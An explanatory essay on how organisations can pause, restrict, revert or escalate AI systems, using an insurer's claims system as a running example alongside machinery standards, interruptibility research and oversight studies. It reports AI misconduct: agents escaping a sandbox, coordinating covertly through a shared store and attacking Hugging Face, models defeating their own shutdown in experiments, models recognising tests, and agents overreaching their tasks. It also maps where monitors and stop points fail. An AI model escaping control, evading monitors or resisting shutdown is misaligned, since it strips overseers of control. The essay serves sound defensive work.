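# The red-button principle: how to pause, restrict, undo or escalate what AI systems do

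## What a stop mechanism for an AI system has to do

The red-button principle holds that an organisation using artificial intelligence must be able, in practice, to halt the system, limit it, undo what it did, or pass the matter to someone with authority. The name refers to the emergency stop button on a machine. The principle applies to any AI-mediated process, meaning one in which an AI system carries out some of the steps, such as deciding insurance claims or maintaining a company's software. A stop mechanism consists of the technical controls that let people halt, limit or reverse such a process, along with the authority and procedures for using them.

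Suppose an insurer buys a language model from an AI firm and builds it into the software that handles household claims. The model compares each claim with the policy and proposes a decision. The software records the decision, closes the file and queues a letter for a mailing contractor to print overnight. One Monday the insurer rewords its policy documents, the model misreads a new clause on water damage, and the system starts to reject valid claims. On Wednesday afternoon a claims handler notices, and someone cuts the power to the servers.

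That prevents further wrong decisions but does little else. The letters in the contractor's queue still go out that night. Nearly three days of wrong rejections remain in the records, and the time limits for appealing them have started. Everyone whose claim had not yet been processed now has to wait, including people with fire or storm damage, whose claims the system was handling correctly.

The insurer needed to be able to pause, restrict, revert and escalate. Pausing means halting the system so that it can resume without losing claims in progress. Restricting means keeping it running with fewer permissions, users or functions, or at a lower speed. Here, the sensible restriction is to let the software keep approving claims but stop it from rejecting them. Reverting means returning software, data or decisions to an earlier state, or remedying what cannot be returned. The insurer can restore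 the old policy wording and reopen the rejected files, but it cannot unsend a letter, so it has to write again and pay. Escalating means passing a case or an incident to a person or body with more authority or knowledge. For example, every water-damage claim could go to an experienced handler, and the fault itself to the head of claims. Cutting the power was a crude pause that did not revert or escalate anything.

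A stop mechanism needs three parts. The technical part is the switch and whatever holds back the mail queue and records what to reverse. The organisational part is a named person with the authority and the duty to use the switch; the handler who noticed the fault may have neither. The procedural part is a way for affected persons to demand correction or a human review. An affected person is anyone who is the subject of the system's actions or is affected by them, whether or not they use the system, so the term includes the claimants in the example, who never used it.

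Opinions differ on how much of the difficulty is technical. In interviews for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, also interviewed, said that companies without the right policies "have no prayer". The two remarks are compatible, and both apply to the insurer, which easily switched its system off but had no plan for the letters.

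Responsibility for the system is also divided. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the AI firm is the provider, which develops and supplies the model. Only the deployer controls the mail queue, but it cannot repair the model, which the provider can correct or withdraw.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous technology, separates an AI model from the program that runs it. The model only produces output. If it outputs a request to send an email, the email goes out only when a program with access to the account sends it. The distinction matters most for an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as files, accounts and payments. An agent's model may produce text that amounts to a refusal to shut down, but the text has no effect until a program executes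 it. That program is ordinary software, so an operator can halt it by revoking its password or digital key, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces.

In practice an agent runs on several such programs, so an operator can halt it in several places but may overlook some of them. The agent also must not be able to access the controls. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and reached the open internet.

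### What machinery safety contributes

Engineers worked out much of this for machines long ago. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action be enough to start an emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as the release of trapped people. It must hold until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

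A further clause, easily overlooked and hard to satisfy, requires a design that lets people press the button without having to consider the effects. The designer has to consider them beforehand. Nobody at the insurer had done so, so a conscientious handler would have had to weigh wrong rejections against delayed payments to people with storm damage, and would probably have rung a manager first. The standard also lets designers limit a button to part of a plant when stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards. The insurer's equivalent would be a switch that stops only water-damage rejections.

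How a machine stops is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains for the company's robot arms. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. Category 1 keeps the power on while the arm slows down along its path, then cuts it once the arm is still. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. On these arms, the red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop. A device such as a light curtain, which detects a person stepping too close, triggers a category 2 stop, after which the arm can resume automatically. ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

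The categories carry over to software fairly well. Killing the insurer's program in the middle of a claim is a category 0 stop. It may leave a payment made but unrecorded, so the program pays again when it restarts. In a category 1 stop, the program accepts no new claims, finishes or cancels the current one, and then shuts down. A category 2 stop keeps the program loaded and its accounts connected so that it can continue later. That is convenient for a routine check but a poor idea when the program itself is at fault, because it keeps all its access. A category 1 stop also takes longer than killing the program, and nobody should let an agent that is emptying a bank account finish its current transfer.

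Whichever category people choose, the aim is a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and the halt itself causes none. The EU's AI Act, which requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, uses the same term. Switching a system off is not always safe, and Perez gives an example. On the evening of 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where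 the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

For the insurer, a safe state has to include people who take over the claims. Servers that are merely dark meet half the definition.

### Four questions and four types of stop

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device, and asks four questions about any stop mechanism. What can people stop, how fast, and with what side effects? Who may stop it, and over whose objection? What evidence justifies doing so? And whose knowledge counts in reaching or contesting that judgement? The last two are separate questions. The insurer might set a trigger, meaning the evidence or signal that justifies an intervention, at a certain share of rejections overturned on appeal. It would still have to settle whose knowledge counts, or who has standing, including whether to consider a junior handler's suspicion or a run of angry phone calls.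 Those were the earliest signs available in the example.

The answers vary with the technology, and Perez sorts them into four types of stop. The simplest is the stop button on an escalator. Anyone can see the hazard, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. Yet in February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they show that a working button does not ensure that someone will press it in time.

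A process plant, such as a refinery, is harder to stop because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a fixed order, at thresholds that technical standards specify in advance. Stopping a train requires coordination, because it changes what the trains behind can safely do, and because a passenger who smells smoke knows something the controller does not. On modern carriages, a passenger's alarm between stations therefore alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, and the driver decides where to stop.

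Agentic AI, the fourth type, combines these difficulties. Its activity is spread over models, tools, cloud services and users, so halting it in one place may leave it running in another, and no single party has the capacity or authority to stop all of it. Unlike an escalator or a train, a capable AI system may also act to defeat its own stop. Perez reports many laboratory demonstrations of this, but cautions that they show only that it is possible and give little evidence of how common it is. The insurer's claims system, as described, can go wrong without such behaviour, because it shares the plant's problem of stopping things in the right order and the railway's problem of a contractor who has not heard the alarm.

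### The red button in AI research

The red button entered AI research because of the possibility that a system might work against its own stop mechanism. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot earns nothing. This gives the robot more incentive to stay indoors, which nobody intended to teach it. By the same logic, a robot that loses reward whenever someone presses a button may learn to disable the button.

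Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour and not as an event in its surroundings. Write π(a|h) for the probability that the agent, left alone, takes action a after a history h, and π_INT(a|h) for the behaviour that the interruption imposes, such as standing still. The agent then takes action a with probability

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h).

Here I(h), between 0 and 1, indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ caps the chance that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as well as it would if it were never interrupted again.

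Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning updates Q(s,a), its estimate of the value of action a in state s, by moving it towards r + γ·max Q(s′,a′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. The maximum is taken over all actions available in the next state, so the update doesn't depend on whether a person forced the agent to take a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually took, forced or not, so shutdowns affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead.

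Because of the cap θ, a press of the stop button can fail to take hold. An agent that people always interrupt at the same spot never explores beyond it, so the proofs let θ approach 1 only gradually. One schedule that suffices is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts the steps and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, a press after a million steps would still fail at that step about 7% of the time. A smaller c makes failure less likely, and holding the button down would soon succeed, but a button that can fail this way would not pass a machinery inspection. The result concerns what a system learns from being stopped, so an operator would still want a plain switch outside the learning process.

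Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Much of the reinforcement learning used to train today's language models relies on such methods. They also did not address scheduled interruptions, where the agent has notice and should put its work in order first. This case is more useful to an organisation that wants an orderly pause.

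The press nonetheless hailed the paper as a way to save the world, a claim that appears nowhere in it. In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz grant for the sake of argument that such a button works, but object to its timing. Someone has to recognise the harm before pressing the button, and the red-button proposals do not explain how. At the insurer, rejections continued for nearly three days before anyone recognised the harm, and even a perfect switch would not have shortened that delay.

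As an alternative, they propose continual testing by an "ethical core", a layer of software underneath the AI system and out of its reach. At intervals, the core copies the running system and tests the copy in a simulated world, in a situation where the right response is known, while the original keeps working. For example, a firewall that has learned to let certain attacks through would fail a test that simulates those attacks. If the copy fails, a small shutdown program takes control of the original, brings it to an orderly state and stops it.

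The scheme depends on the copy not recognising the test, and evidence since 2018 makes that doubtful. Perez notes that models in the shutdown experiments often suspect that someone is testing them. Arnold and Scheutz concede that a pass guarantees nothing. Their proposal also ends in a shutdown, so they object to relying on the button alone. They call the button "just one form of back-up, not the safeguard entire".

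ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards. Process plants also have relief valves and physical containment in case the shutdown fails. The insurer could have tested the reworded policy on a few hundred old claims before Monday and had a person check a sample of each day's rejections. Either check might have caught the fault by Monday evening. The stop is for faults that such checks miss, and even a stop on Wednesday would keep the fault from affecting the people whose claims were due to be processed on Thursday.

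## When to intervene, and when to hand over to a person

The insurer's claims system rejected valid claims for nearly three days before a handler noticed. Claimants had already begun to ring, but nobody had decided in advance which signs would justify intervening, so switchboard staff treated the calls as a nuisance. The insurer could have used five kinds of trigger: automatic limits, monitors of the system's behaviour, staff reports, complaints and warnings from outside.

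An automatic limit is a ceiling on something countable, such as the money a system spends in a day, the share of its transactions that fail, or the number of times it repeats an attempt. Software can enforce it at any hour without understanding the task. The AI firm Anthropic sets such a limit in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. A limit catches only faults that affect what somebody chose to count. A ceiling on daily rejections would probably have been triggered at the insurer on Monday, but it would have missed a fault that rejected the wrong claims without changing the total.

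A behaviour monitor assesses the actions themselves. One example is the checking model in Claude Code, which applies more than twenty rules, including rules against mass deletions, disabling logs and sending internal data elsewhere. Its designers give it the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so that a plausible excuse cannot affect the verdict. Actions need checking as they happen because an agent can delete a customer database while producing an accurate report. The 2026 paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing output alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors.

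Staff and customers notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but usually only after some harm has reached them. Twenty complaints about the same policy clause suggest a fault in the system rather than a problem with one decision.

Outside warnings come from other firms, security researchers or regulators, often without a diagnosis, but people can still act on them. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. If its staff had needed to identify the cause first, the intrusion would have continued while they looked. The insurer's handler likewise needed only evidence that the system was rejecting valid claims, and could act before anyone found the reworded clause.

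### Why gradual drift escapes notice

Many limits and monitors check one step or one day at a time, so they can miss a slow change. Suppose the insurer normally rejects 8% of claims and sets an alarm to go off if the rate rises by more than one percentage point from one day to the next. If errors push the rate up by 0.2 points a day, the insurer will be rejecting 14% of claims after thirty days without the alarm having gone off.

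A comparison with a fixed baseline would eventually reveal this. A cumulative sum usually reveals it sooner, by adding up small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − b − k)

Here x_t is the day's rejection rate, b is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm fires when S_t passes a set limit. With a baseline of 8%, an allowance of 0.5 points and a limit of 5 points, it fires on the tenth day, when the rate has reached 10%. Real rates fluctuate, so the day would vary, and a lower limit would give earlier warnings but more false ones. The baseline has to stay fixed, because if the insurer recalculates it every month from recent data, it drifts along with the rejection rate.

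An agent's drift beyond its task is harder to count. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked. Because each action was permitted, someone has to compare the accumulated changes with the original request from time to time to catch the drift. Limits on blocked actions also help. Claude Code's limit of three in a row catches a loop, and its limit of twenty in total catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with harmless ones.

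Aviation has the same difficulty with landings. Pilots check at a set height, called a gate, that the aircraft has the right speed, path and configuration. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice to airlines, warns that an approach can pass this check and become unstable afterwards, so crews must keep monitoring until they land. Perez finds a similar weakness in legal institutions, which can stop a harm once it is visible but are much worse at interrupting small harms before they add up.

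### Weighing the harm against the cost of stopping

A trigger is evidence of harm, and seldom proof. Let p be the probability, given that evidence, that the system is at fault. Let H be the harm that would follow if nobody intervened, and C the cost of stopping. Continuing then loses p × H on average, while a stop that prevents all the harm loses C. It is better to stop when

p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

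H should include harm to people outside the firm, because otherwise the rule would protect only the firm's accounts. It should leave out harm already done, which no stop can prevent. C includes the harm the stop itself causes, such as late payments to people with storm damage.

Suppose the insurer handles claims in batches, and one batch in 1,000 is faulty. An alarm goes off for 95% of faulty batches and 2% of sound ones. In 100,000 batches, the 100 faulty ones set off 95 alarms and the 99,900 sound ones set off 1,998. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are genuine, or about 4.5%. The share is this low because sound batches are so common that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Many people would guess a much higher figure for an alarm that catches 95% of faults.

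A faulty batch does 400,000 euros of harm, and stopping the system costs 20,000. After an alarm, continuing has an expected loss of about 18,200 euros, so it is slightly better than stopping. The insurer can also restrict the system, for example by holding back rejections and letters while someone checks a few files. If that costs 2,000 euros and prevents 80% of the harm, the expected loss is 2,000 plus a fifth of 18,200, or about 5,600 euros, which makes restriction clearly the best of the three options.

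The restriction is also the most robust option, which matters because p and H are usually guesses. If the harm were 450,000 euros instead of 400,000, stopping would beat continuing, but the restriction is better than either for any harm between about 55,000 and 2 million euros. With the harm at 400,000, it is best whenever the probability of a fault is between about 0.6% and 22.5%. Above that, the insurer should stop, because the fifth of the harm that the restriction lets through costs too much. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the probability from 4.5% to about 69%, and the insurer should then stop. But two monitors built on the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence of a fault.

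*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a similar choice in industrial maintenance. New systems for predicting breakdowns often raise false alarms, so acting on every warning would lead to needless repairs. An operator warned about a pump might keep a spare ready and let the old one run, partly to learn whether the prediction was right. Like the restriction at the insurer, the spare limits the damage at little cost.

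Even with better estimates, the rule would treat a certain loss of 20,000 euros as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 20 million. But a firm that could not survive the larger loss, or would impose it on other people, has reason to stop at a lower probability.

### Handing over a single case

Escalation can concern a single claim or the system as a whole. For single cases the classic rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Chow gave a classifier a "reject option", meaning that it may decline to decide. (At the insurer, that would mean passing a claim to a handler, which is quite different from refusing to pay it.) Let c be the system's confidence, the probability that its preferred answer is right. If an error costs E and a review costs R, deciding automatically loses (1 − c) × E on average. The system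 should therefore hand over when

c < 1 − R/E.

If a review costs 30 euros and a wrong decision costs 600, the system should hand a claim to a person whenever it is less than 95% confident in its decision. Chow showed that no other rule gives a lower error rate for the same share of cases handed over.

The simple version assumes reviewers are always right. If they err in 2% of cases, review costs 30 euros plus 2% of 600 euros, and the threshold falls to 93%. The insurer may also want different thresholds for different decisions, because a wrong rejection can leave a family with a flooded kitchen, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

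Chow's rule also needs accurate confidence figures, so that the system is right in about 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence. The rule sends only doubtful cases to a person, so it does not catch mistakes made with high confidence. The insurer's model misread the new clause the same way each time and may well have reported high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of confident decisions could catch such mistakes.

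Reviewing individual cases also produces evidence about the system. Herrmann argues that intervention should be an exception, and that an organisation whose staff repeatedly have to intervene should replace or reconfigure the system. At the insurer, a rising share of overturned decisions should count as a trigger on its own.

### Escalating an incident

When the whole system may be at fault, an organisation needs an escalation ladder, which lists who must respond, by when, and what happens if they don't. Suppose the insurer's alarm goes off at two in the afternoon and the contractor starts printing letters at eight. The ladder might look like this.

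| Time after the alarm | Who must decide | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Nobody; the software acts | The software holds all rejections and letters |
| 15 minutes | The handler on duty | The alarm goes to the head of claims |
| 1 hour | The head of claims | The software pauses all claims and alerts the executive on call |
| 4 hours | The executive on call | The pause continues until someone with authority ends it |

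The time allowed for each step has to suit the system's stop latency, the time from the first harmful action to the last one that takes effect. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so the first step is automatic. The last deadline falls two hours before printing starts. Opening the alert does not count as an answer, since someone can read it on a phone and go back to a meeting. All claims are paused only after an hour, when two people have failed to respond, because the pause hurts people with storm damage.

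The default matters most when nobody is available to respond. If Claude Code reaches its limit of blocked actions in a session with no user to ask, the program terminates. Many organisations have the opposite default without having chosen it, so the alarm goes to an inbox while the system keeps running.

### Why people fail to act

Even a clear trigger does little if people ignore it. Airlines require pilots to go around, meaning climb away and try again, when an approach is unstable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. AIN's trade-press article *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still puts the go-around share at 3% to 5%.

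The full report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), draws on surveys of pilots and managers. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, managers paid little attention to violations, and the industry had come to accept these violations. The Civil Aviation Authority gives another reason. Most unstable approaches end uneventfully, and crews can mistake that for evidence that they had enough margin. In its data for 2024 and 2025, continuing an unstable approach made a later adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. These events were most often hard or deep landings or tail strikes.

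The trigger is partly to blame. Go-arounds have their own dangers, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one in ten. Blajev and Curtis therefore conclude, much as the insurer should, that a crew should go around only when continuing is riskier. They concede that existing guidance may require go-arounds on very low-risk approaches. Pilots who regularly see a rule require unnecessary go-arounds will probably trust it less when one is needed.

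Pressing the button at Davis station in Somerville required no such judgement. About a dozen people walked past the trapped man, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, and the first emergency call came after roughly 18 minutes. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, but none of them pressed the button. Perez contrasts this with camera footage of public conflicts, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten. In the July accident, the person who pressed the button was directly ahead of the rider who fell, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The people who passed in February were on the staircase alongside, so they may have thought the escalator was somebody else's responsibility.

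People overseeing AI often have no visible emergency to respond to. They tend to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it (automation bias), and they become less vigilant after many uneventful cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands while working on a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a live database would probably do better. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

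Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The defective code still passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking overseers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard.

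A visible failure may restore attention, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and across the whole experiment an earlier visible failure made no difference. They do fit what people said in interviews, where one participant described an invented citation that "snapped me out of it".

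The evidence that fewer requests remedy fatigue is mixed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested three permission designs with an agent that attempted seven actions beyond its task. Participants approved 40% of these overreaching actions when they had to decide on all 18 of the agent's actions, and 46% in an automatic mode that referred all seven to them. Participants who had written their own standing rules saw about 11 requests each, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions among them. Including the actions that their rules allowed or blocked automatically, about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead.

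Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more informative. They may find a plan easier to judge than a line of code, or more worth the effort. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts. These users were far from passive, but objecting after the agent has acted cannot prevent harm such as the deletion of a file.

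Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without asking more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. New users let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is sensible for mistakes they can see and reverse.

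People who check one part of an AI agent's work carefully may not check another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents.

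*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial verification tasks. The exact percentages in these findings may therefore not carry over to an insurer's office. But the laboratory results, the survey and the aviation record all give reason to doubt a stop mechanism that relies on someone staying alert.

### Defaults, automatic stops and their price

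One answer is to decide as much as possible before the incident. The Civil Aviation Authority makes the go-around the normal outcome of an unstable approach, so crews no longer have to find a reason to stop. It expects a captain who continues the approach to have in mind a specific hazard that makes going around riskier. Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts for unstable approaches could be the single most effective improvement, because they remove many of the psychological obstacles to going around.

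Automatic checks did much better than people in Anthropic's experiment. They blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic sells the product and had reason to hope for this result, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason alone. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The check also raises false alarms. In figures Anthropic published for an earlier version, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Under the decision rule, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a missed dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. That is easily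 true for actions on a scratch file but may not be for actions on a production database. The estimate is rough because the miss rates are based on only 52 real cases.

A false alarm is also less disruptive if it doesn't halt everything. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a mistaken block usually just means one more attempt.

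Refusing by default can be far more disruptive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that can destroy data and that AI applications use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. If these tools refused to run without the user's confirmation, no destructive action would go unapproved, but 71% of application-tool combinations would end in a refusal. Most programs that connect models to such tools do not display the confirmation request, so many of these refusals could be avoided if the programs added that feature.

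People switch off alarms that interrupt them too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Organisations should therefore count how often people override or disable their alarms. A stricter threshold may look safer but leave the system with no check if it leads people to switch the alarms off.

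## Pausing a running system

Someone who decides to stop an agent also has to choose where to stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that there is "no single plug to pull" because powerful AI systems run across many computers.

In one hypothetical case, the insurer replaces its claims software with an agent that reads each claim, books a surveyor, pays the claimant and writes the letter. The agent's program runs on a server that the insurer rents from a cloud company. Whenever the program needs the next step, it sends a request to the model, which runs on the model provider's servers. Perez lists six places where people can halt such a system, but a halt at any one of them leaves something running or unresolved.

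| Place | What stops | What carries on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | The provider |
| The interfaces to tools | Use of the tool in question | The program, which may retry or find another route | The deployer |
| The program's server | The program | The model, for its other users; the program may start again elsewhere | The deployer or the cloud company |
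| The model's servers | Answers to requests | The program, with the tool calls it has already made | The provider |
| The processors | Access to computing power | Chips that firms already have | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | The data centre or the electricity company |

To pause the agent at the model, the provider can refuse requests from the insurer's account. The agent then gets no new instructions, but if the model has just issued an instruction to pay forty claims, the program can still pay them without another request. The block also fails if the program automatically switches to another provider's model when the usual one doesn't respond, a fallback firms set up to keep services running during outages.

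The insurer itself controls the interfaces that connect the program to the bank, the mail and the surveyors' calendar. Closing the connection to the bank stops payments by that route. But an agent assigned to settle claims may treat this as an obstacle and email the accounts department to ask for the payment.

Shutting down the program's server comes closest to unplugging the agent. But cloud software often restarts a stopped program, on another machine if necessary, so the insurer also has to turn off the automatic restart. Shutting down the model's servers affects every other customer who depends on them, and the insurer's program keeps carrying out the instructions it already has.

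Controls built into chips are mostly proposals. Export controls restrict who may acquire advanced chips, but not what happens on chips that a firm already has. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a licence that had to be renewed periodically. If nobody renewed it, the chips would stop, whereas today they run until someone intervenes. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. Unless the licences were very short, they would also be of little use for stopping a system quickly.

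Cutting the power reliably stops the equipment it feeds. It may also corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it cannot recall a payment.

Perez does not consider the list complete. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart communicated through a shared store of software components, which they should have been able to read but not alter. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The store was a seventh place to intervene. Closing it would have made it harder for the agents to act together, though it would not have stopped any individual agent.

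### Choosing the least disruptive stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the ways to stop a running system into intervention levels. These range from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which the system acts. Each level has one or more owners who can carry out a shutdown order, and they may not be the AI system's developer or owner.

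This resembles Perez's list, but CSET pays more attention to how much each action stops. At the network level, an operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, an operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The amount of disruption therefore doesn't depend only on the level at which the operator acts. Disconnecting one machine may do less collateral damage than blocking a model for an entire company.

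The guide advises people to look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. Closing the bank connection, for example, isn't enough if the agent can still get payments made by email. Blocking an account or an address may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination between the firms that control them.

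Before issuing an order, somebody has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The insurer can settle much of this in advance. For example, it could keep a list of out-of-hours telephone numbers for the provider, the cloud company and the mailing contractor at almost no cost.

A narrow stop also has to be built before anyone needs it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Some commercial products now let operators choose how much to stop. The "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

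Choosing the least disruptive measure requires a diagnosis, which people often lack in the first hour. If they guess wrong, a narrow stop lets the harm continue. Without a diagnosis, it makes sense to stop broadly and then release what proves safe. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume.

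### A clean pause, step by step

When an insurer's head of claims orders a pause, the software first has to check who is giving the order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Without a check, an impostor could use the stop mechanism for sabotage. But the check must not delay a genuine stop, so the insurer should do most of it beforehand, for example by putting the button in a console where authorised staff are already logged in. The software should also check that the person is allowed to give this particular order. A junior claims handler might be allowed to hold every letter but not to delete anything.

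Next, the system stops accepting work. New claims go to a waiting list, where staff can pick out the urgent ones. The insurer also has to suspend scheduled tasks, or an agent that has set a reminder to follow up with a surveyor at four o'clock will start again at four.

If an agent is paused partway through a payment, it should normally finish it, as in a category 1 stop, so that it does not pay the claimant twice later. If the payments themselves are the problem, the software should cancel whatever it can. The insurer should decide in advance whether to finish or cancel each kind of action, since few people will think clearly about double payments during an incident. It also needs to set a time limit, perhaps two minutes, after which the software kills anything still running.

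Other work has left the agent but is still waiting in queues, such as letters to be printed and that night's batch of bank payments. The pause has to reach every queue, including the contractor's. The insurer should freeze the queued items rather than delete them, because many of the letters are probably correct.

The software then saves the state and the logs. The state records how far each claim has progressed, so the system doesn't repeat or skip a step when it resumes. The logs record what the agent did and what information it had. The software has to save both somewhere the agent cannot write to, before anyone cuts the power.

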